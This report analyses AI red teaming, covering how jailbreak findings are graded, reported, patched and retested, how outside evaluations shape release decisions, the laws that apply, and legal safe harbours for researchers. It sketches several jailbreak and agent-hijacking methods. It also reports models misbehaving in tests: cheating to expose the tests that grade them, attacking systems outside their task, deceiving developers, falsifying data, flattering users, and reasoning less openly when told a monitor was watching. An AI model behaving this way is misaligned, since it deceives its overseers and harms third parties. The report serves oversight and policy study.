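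A developer needs the full record of an attack because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. OpenAI asked outside red teamers for whole attack trajectories so that its staff could repeat them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer also needs to know which version was attacked, since safeguards keep changing before a launch. UK AISI began its work on ChatGPT Agent by attacking an older model, o3, with older safeguards. OpenAI's count of universal attacks covers those that later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent as well.

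OpenAI grades a jailbreak's severity in two steps. It first measures coverage gain, or how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak unlocks. If there is a gain, it then measures capability degradation, or how much worse the model performs while jailbroken. For example, a trick that makes the model answer everything in a cipher might unlock a lot of forbidden behaviour but leave the model unable to write a working attack. For hacking, OpenAI screens jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench, then uses the full benchmark to see how much skill the model has kept. Other developers may grade differently, and in September 2026 OpenAI was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

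Attacker skill is harder to grade, because finding a jailbreak takes more skill than using one. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have neither advantage, so they would find the same jailbreaks much more slowly. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a person with no skill can paste it in. A good report therefore states how hard the attack was to discover and how hard it is to repeat.

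### From report to regression test

UK AISI's universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent went through a loop with six steps:

1. UK AISI reported an attack to OpenAI in detail.
2. OpenAI triaged the report, which means checking that the attack was real and deciding who should deal with it. Under the protocol OpenAI wrote for flaws that emerge after launch, a rapid remediation team reproduces the jailbreak and confirms that the automated systems missed it.
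3. OpenAI fixed the gap. Its options included patching a filter, rewriting a policy and retraining the model.
4. UK AISI retested the safeguards by attacking the updated prototype. The two sides went through four rounds of attacks and patches.
5. OpenAI used the attacks for regression tests, to catch any old holes that later changes had reopened.
6. OpenAI recorded the outcome in the system card.

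The fix was less complete than the word "patched" suggests. In the regression test, OpenAI ran its monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught about 84 per cent of the content it should have caught, leaving other layers, such as the model's own refusals, to stop the rest.

One of those layers is banning accounts, and OpenAI used the red teamers to test that too. It sent two days of their traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every red teamer active then ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

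In the card, OpenAI reports seven universal attacks, says it has patched them all, and promises to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. This suggests that no outside group had retested the last fixes when OpenAI published the card on July 17.

### Who hears about a finding, and when

Testers can report a finding fastest by talking directly with the developer's engineers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings with UK AISI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, some with the technical teams responsible for particular problems. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to what UK AISI found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions daily contact during critical phases. An engineer can ask the tester what an attack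 did and send back a changed filter within days. However, these conversations leave little for outsiders to read, and the engineers who repair a filter don't usually decide whether to launch.

An interim report gives the company results while it can still act on them, though it may have little time to do so. According to miclchen, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model six days later, on August 7, which left only three full working days to respond.

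Six days is enough time to change a filter, but not to retrain a model and then repeat an evaluation that had taken METR three weeks. METR's main conclusion was reassuring, so OpenAI had no urgent repair to make. But METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that when METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the review detected many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. OpenAI could hardly have trained the model to stop cheating in three working days.

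METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and shared preliminary findings on November 14. It published its report on November 19.

A final written report reaches the most readers but usually arrives too late to change the release. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the GPT-5 report to August 7, the day the model came out. OpenAI's communications and legal teams receive such a report first because they have to approve it. The evaluator also needs information from the company to write it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed without verification that OpenAI's assurances were true, including one that training had not pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

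A government institute can also brief a developer in confidence. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute works with developers to help them strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of the risks, so the company is only one of its audiences. Such a briefing can include attack details that neither side would publish, and it can be quick. For example, on August 3, 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test that had begun nine days earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their technical teams worked with the institutes on flaws in safeguards, and neither company names a more senior recipient.

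Findings can reach OpenAI's leadership through an internal Safeguards Report, which includes details left out of the system card because they could help attackers. For GPT-6 Astra, this report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough for release. A tester's finding may matter as much for what it adds to that report as for the fix it leads to.

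### What UK AISI and US CAISI found in 2025

US CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built. The team found the two best-known flaws later, while attacking the released product. Under certain circumstances, these flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

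CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker uses planted text to take over the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, which it reported immediately. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

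This case shows the risk of triaging too early. The attack was severe because it combined weaknesses. Someone who graded each software flaw separately would have rated both harmless, and someone who tested only the model's resistance to planted text would have missed the software flaws.

UK AISI spent more of its time on safeguards against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. UK AISI also found configuration errors in the product that a team testing only the model would have missed. These errors let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

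The two institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Testers got past one early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack encoded a whole harmful exchange so that the filters could not recognise it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built a system that kept improving a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences.

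| Testers and target | Found before or after release | What they found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent | Before | 7 universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven and promised further testing |
| FAR.AI, a research non-profit, on the same safeguards | Before | 3 partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing | No specific repair reported |
| US CAISI, security of ChatGPT Agent | After | 2 vulnerabilities, joined into one attack | OpenAI fixed both within one business day |
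| UK AISI, biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI does not separate them | More than a dozen reports | Changes to the product, enforcement and filters |
| UK AISI and US CAISI, Anthropic's classifiers | Both | Five examples given, without a total | Patches and a restructured system; work on one attack continued |

The seven universal attacks and the dozen-odd reports probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. All these figures come from the developers, who chose which successes to describe. Even so, the companies had little reason to invent vulnerabilities in their own products, and the reports include UK AISI's judgement that OpenAI's full system had become substantially stronger. UK AISI could still find universal attacks towards the end, but doing so was much harder. It took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably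 have noticed and banned a real attacker.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious hacking requests and asked it to test the safeguards. In six hours, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden content from the model on every request in the set. It also worked in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

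A finding stays open until someone repeats the attack against the version that users will get. The new filter may work in the laboratory but be missing or wrongly set in the product, and the faulty test version shows that such mistakes happen. A fix may also block the exact wording in the report but miss a slightly different one. Because developers often make several changes at once, a later change can undo an earlier repair.

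A single failed attempt would not show that a fix had worked either. Suppose that an attack works half the time, as CAISI's did on ChatGPT Agent. If the developer had fixed nothing, one retest would still fail half the time, but five independent attempts would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). Five failures in a row would therefore be fairly good evidence that something had changed. An attack that works one time in ten would have to fail 29 times in a row to give similar confidence.

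OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards worked. In separate campaigns, outside red teamers found other cyber jailbreaks, and the final configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity ones. This shows that the safeguards were running and stopped some serious attacks, but not that they stopped UK AISI's. OpenAI could also have repeated UK AISI's attack itself, which would have been worth doing, but the people who devised a jailbreak usually know best how to alter it when it stops working. When GPT-5.5 was released, OpenAI had responded to UK AISI's serious finding, but UK AISI had not confirmed the fix.

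### What developers can and cannot patch

A gap in a filter is the easiest kind of problem to fix. The developer can change the filter without altering the model, often within days, and test it against the attack that got through. Flaws in ordinary software can be just as quick to repair, as in the ChatGPT Agent case.

Some gaps keep returning in new forms because they share an underlying cause. A developer can block one planted instruction in a web page, but an agent still has to read untrusted pages to be useful. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection "for years to come". Anthropic decided to restructure its safeguards to try to address this kind of problem. Restructuring takes more work and time than a patch, but it can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

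Developers generally can't remove a dangerous ability from a model, but they can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it and restrict who gets access. For example, with its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that show a software flaw is real. In Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent. The difference comes from the safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeated them could give an attacker much of what OpenAI reserves for defenders. After red teamers find a dangerous ability, the developer therefore has to keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is in use.

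A tendency learned in training is also hard to remove. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to expose the secret tests that would grade its work. The cheating was so common that METR could not settle on a measure of the model's abilities. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success.

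METR found this cheating in the final checkpoint, when there was little chance of retraining the model before release. A filter could block certain actions, but it would not change the model's tendency to cheat. OpenAI's main options were to warn users, monitor the model's work and train the next model differently.

### Retesting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1

OpenAI retested the safeguards and the model's behaviour for Astra, which was released ten weeks after METR's report. Regression tests on the older jailbreaks found no material decline. OpenAI also tried systematic variations on established attacks, which is a better test than repeating them word for word. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. However, its automated search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and was still testing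 them when it published the system card.

One measured part of Astra's automated red teaming took computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, not counting the attacking models. OpenAI had used over 700,000 such hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The two figures cover different parts of the work, so the lower one doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less.

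Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards and could see which stage of the system blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, though they may have found weaker ones. The card's section on red teaming for jailbreaks does not mention UK AISI. OpenAI had said that its regression tests would cover all jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so they should have included the one UK AISI found in GPT-5.5, but the card does not give a separate result for that jailbreak.

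A retest should also check whether a repair has made the model less useful. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biological requests they were meant to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they allowed only 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. That is a good trade for dangerous biology, although researchers whose harmless requests are refused may disagree.

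Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the behavioural retests. In one, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks, but they could steal an answer by attacking an easier target planted in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or restriction 64 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for Astra. OpenAI built both tests after the July break-in at Hugging Face or after Astra's training, and did not train Astra on copies of them.

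METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides its misbehaviour better.

Astra has some of the abilities that would make this possible. When OpenAI told it to attack the planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote out less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of them. This is a reason to rely more on what the model does than on what it writes about its plans. It does not show that Astra's better behaviour was an act. But Astra did not improve in every area,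 as AISI saw more supply-chain attacks in its simulations.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. During cyber tests, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. According to eWeek, Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. Training had weakened the tendency without removing it, though Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in the real world. UK AISI could not check the improvement before Mythos 5.1 launched.

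## What findings can do to a release

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without waiting for UK AISI to check it, and no rule required the company to wait. An outside tester could have any of three powers over a release. The power to inform lets the tester report a result, which the developer can act on or ignore. The power to trigger a duty to respond lets the tester oblige the developer to fix the problem, retest, or explain in writing why it will go ahead. The power to block lets the tester stop the release, either directly or through an authority that acts on the findings.

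A developer may decide to delay a launch after reading a red team's report, but it is free to launch anyway.

### What the frameworks promise

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide for outside testing, but with qualifications, which Charnock and colleagues quote. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Somebody could check whether OpenAI's conditions were met, for example whether a qualified evaluator was free. "As appropriate" leaves the decision to the developer, which could skip outside testing and still claim to have followed its framework.

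This wording gives outsiders only a conditional power to inform. In their proposals for evaluators who work inside a company, Charnock and colleagues describe what a duty to respond might involve. The developer would publish a report on which recommendations it will adopt, followed by updates on its progress. The same duty could apply to ordinary pre-release tests if the developer had to answer before launch.

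Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. The study measured what companies had written by 2025, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain. However, a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so firmer commitments were possible.

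The companies themselves can block a release. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", which come before staff can use Astra models widely as coding agents. In September 2024 it had announced that its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Transluce can take disputes to that committee, so it can inform people who can block a release, but it cannot block one itself.

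### Four release decisions

| Model | Warning before release | Where the decisive evidence came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot | Outside and internal tests agreed about the snapshot; internal tests supported the final version | Anthropic released a later version |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | Internal for the release; largely users' reactions for the withdrawal | OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days |
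| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | High levels of deception and a tendency to exceed instructions | Internal | OpenAI shelved it |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unfavourable results from UK AISI and a caveat from Apollo | Internal | OpenAI released it and published the outside results |

Of these cases, Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 came closest to an outside veto. Apollo found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying the model internally or externally. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that this largely matched its own observations. It thought the main cause was a tendency to obey harmful instructions too readily, which it had since largely corrected. Anthropic did not release the snapshot, but it had its own reasons for holding it back, so the case does not show that Apollo would have prevailed if the company had disagreed. Anthropic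 also relied on its own tests, rather than a new assessment from Apollo, to judge that the later version was good enough.

OpenAI overrode a warning from expert testers when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account of May 2, 2025, some testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. The testers' unease was hard to weigh against these favourable figures because they couldn't express it as a score, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. It launched the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained. It then promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

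In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act against its commercial interests, but it was easier than some because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it.

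OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. In August, it told Axios that after internal evaluations it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Because of the results, it also planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to other vetted defenders later.

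Outside tests of Astra's behaviour gave less favourable results than OpenAI's own. UK AISI gave the model difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

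Clearer instructions removed most of the problem but not all of it. In the reasoning that UK AISI examined, Astra regularly considered what the challenge allowed and often went ahead anyway. It frequently tried to ask for permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated replies. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so UK AISI could not say how likely it was to attack real targets. UK AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

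Apollo tested Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long Astra was set to reason, its reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

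OpenAI released Astra because its own evaluations, taken together, showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. In simulations based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Sol was the relevant comparison because customers would have kept using it if OpenAI had blocked Astra. But Astra was also better at hacking, so it could do more damage when it did misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected more broadly to judging alignment by counts of flags on everyday tasks.

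OpenAI deserves credit for putting the outside results in the system card. Its shorter safety overview lists seven points about the launch and mentions neither UK AISI's result nor Apollo's caveat. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It does not give the limit as a number, so outsiders will find it hard to hold the company to the promise.

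None of the four cases shows an outside finding stopping a release the developer wanted to make. All four are prominent, however, and an outside warning that led a company to quietly postpone a launch might never become public.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests. Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code exempts models shown to be comparably safe, which could cover many routine updates. It also exempts developers that cannot find qualified evaluators, an exception that applies more often when there are fewer evaluators. Developers that use it must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

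Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The developer uses the evaluator's findings to judge for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. An evaluator could not make such a request but could supply the evidence for it.

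Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little, since a framework that repeatedly qualifies its commitments with "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

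The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois' SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, which is more outside scrutiny than California requires. But the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which mainly concerns the company's framework and disclosures, and the law does not tie the audit to any launch. A developer that releases several models a year will launch most of them between audits, so the auditor may not discover that the company broke its own rules until the model has been on sale for months.

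Britain relies on voluntary cooperation, so UK AISI had no legal right to test Mythos 5.1. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not specified what the legislation would require or when it would come.

The US federal government also relies on voluntary promises. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor by December 31. The companies also accepted January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord carries no penalties for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

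### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test | What government could do before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
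| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval that a developer would need to release a model | New bill; not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Test before internal or external use, enforce safety standards and block release | Discussion draft; not law |

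Unlike the others, the MONITOR Act has a licensing system that keeps an advanced model unreleased until the regulator approves it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a launch. Licensing puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up safe models by failing to decide.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in how a company develops its models. US CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the Act's timing its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

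None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal backing from both parties, and its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In July, Restrepo thought the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican co-leader, has not formally joined the revised version.

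As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The three proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. In contrast, the draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September combined a power to block models with a provision to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

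### The case for a binding veto

The argument for letting someone outside the company block a release depends on five premises:

1. Some models are too dangerous to release as they are, and testing can identify at least some of them.
2. A developer will sometimes want to release such a model anyway.
3. Publicity or a duty to respond will not always stop it.
4. An outside body can judge the evidence well enough to decide.
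5. Releasing a dangerous model does more harm than delaying a safe one.

There is good evidence that testers can recognise serious problems before release. Apollo and Anthropic both did so with the Opus 4 snapshot, as did OpenAI's staff with GPT-6.1 Astra. Testing is less dependable when a model suspects it is being tested.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite a warning but held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In a coalition letter to senators published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and that they wanted government standards and mandatory independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and could gain work if audits became mandatory. Even so, the premise requires only that some developer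 will sometimes make a bad decision, which is hard to doubt when some companies report no outside testing.

The third premise is partly untested. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 even though UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards, and Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only "OpenAI's word" that the model was safe to release. This shows the limits of a power to inform, but not that a duty to respond would fail, because OpenAI had no such duty.

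The main difficulty for the fourth premise is that evaluators are scarce. Apollo could not draw a firm conclusion about Astra in three days, and a tester in that position has no good basis for blocking a model or clearing it. A binding verdict would also give a developer more reason to look for a lenient evaluator, if it could still choose its own. The three federal proposals partly address this by giving the government the final decision. But somebody still has to do the testing, and the companies in the White House accord are all looking for auditors at the same time.

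False alarms bear on the fifth premise. Suppose that 10 of every 200 models are too dangerous to release, and that testers veto 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the safe ones. They would block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of their vetoes would be mistakes. Giving them a veto would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as delaying a safe one (19 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.1). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would clearly meet that threshold, but one that flatters its users might not. A veto should therefore cover only severe risks.

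Delaying a release also has safety downsides. Defenders go without a tool that could help them find flaws, and customers keep using an older model that may behave worse. These downsides are much smaller for a temporary hold than for an outright ban. A hold of 20 business days, the usual benchmark for a thorough evaluation, would give testers time to repeat a surprising result and the developer time to fix the problem.

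Liability is another objection to letting private evaluators decide whether a model is released. An evaluator could face a claim for lost revenue if it blocked a safe model, or claims from people harmed if it cleared a dangerous one. Fear of such claims could distort its judgement, so a public authority is better placed to make the decision. Developers might also use official approval as a defence in court, which is a reason to keep them liable after a model passes. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

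These objections apply more strongly to a permanent veto by a private evaluator than to a temporary hold that a public authority imposes for published reasons. A veto or hold that covered only public release would not be enough, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

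## Permission to test, and tests that harm outsiders

In red teaming, authorisation covers who may attack a model and what the test may touch. A contract with the developer usually settles who may attack, but it cannot fully settle what the test may touch, because a developer can permit attacks only on its own model and computers. In 2026, tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reached people and organisations that never agreed to take part.

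### Researchers without a contract

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model, but the developer's terms of service may forbid it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. The terms let a company close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, or sue the researcher. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing images.

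Two US laws add to testers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. The policy also defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover testing a model for bias.

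It is hard to know how much research these threats prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do safety research, which leaves out anyone the threats had deterred. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But they described researchers choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble, and favouring Meta's Llama models partly because they could run them on their own computers, so no company could close their account. OpenAI's normal enforcement process caught even its own red teamers for ChatGPT Agent, and an uninvited researcher sending the same requests would probably have been banned permanently.

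Researchers without a contract mostly work after release because they cannot use the model before then. They can test the finished product, which may have features that pre-release testers did not see. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found in released systems, including safeguards that failed in less widely used languages and ways to remove the safeguards by retraining the model through the developer's own service. Developers had either missed these flaws or left them unfixed. Outsiders can also study questions that a company has little reason to fund, such as whether its model copies artists' work.

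### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to try not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal, and to restore accounts closed wrongly. Researchers would have to stay within scope, respect privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

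One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper argues that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could judge afterwards, so a criminal who never reported the flaw would not qualify. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a developer has to decide immediately whether to stop someone who is asking for help with a pathogen. The paper therefore suggests that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by those they approve.

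In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, which made their promises much less useful to a researcher with embarrassing results. A developer can also waive only its own claims, so it cannot protect a researcher from prosecution or from a lawsuit by someone else whom the research harmed.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had bug bounties in 2024, but safe harbours at the time mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though some wording remained ambiguous. Outsiders can report security and safety problems to Anthropic through several channels, including a public form for security vulnerabilities. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party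 AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's existing safe harbour for security research. HackerOne's guidance on the existing safe harbour excludes research done for extortion. Under that guidance, disputes about good faith are judged by common practice among security researchers, which is fairer than letting the company decide.

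Researchers also need to know where to send a report. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but people who find flaws in AI models do not. If many companies build products on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them as well as the developer. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for coordinated flaw disclosure, adapted from the way researchers report software flaws. It includes a process for adjudicating reports, which AI needs more than ordinary software does because people may well disagree about whether a model's answer is biased, while few would dispute that a program exposing private files has a flaw.

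### Three tests that reached real organisations

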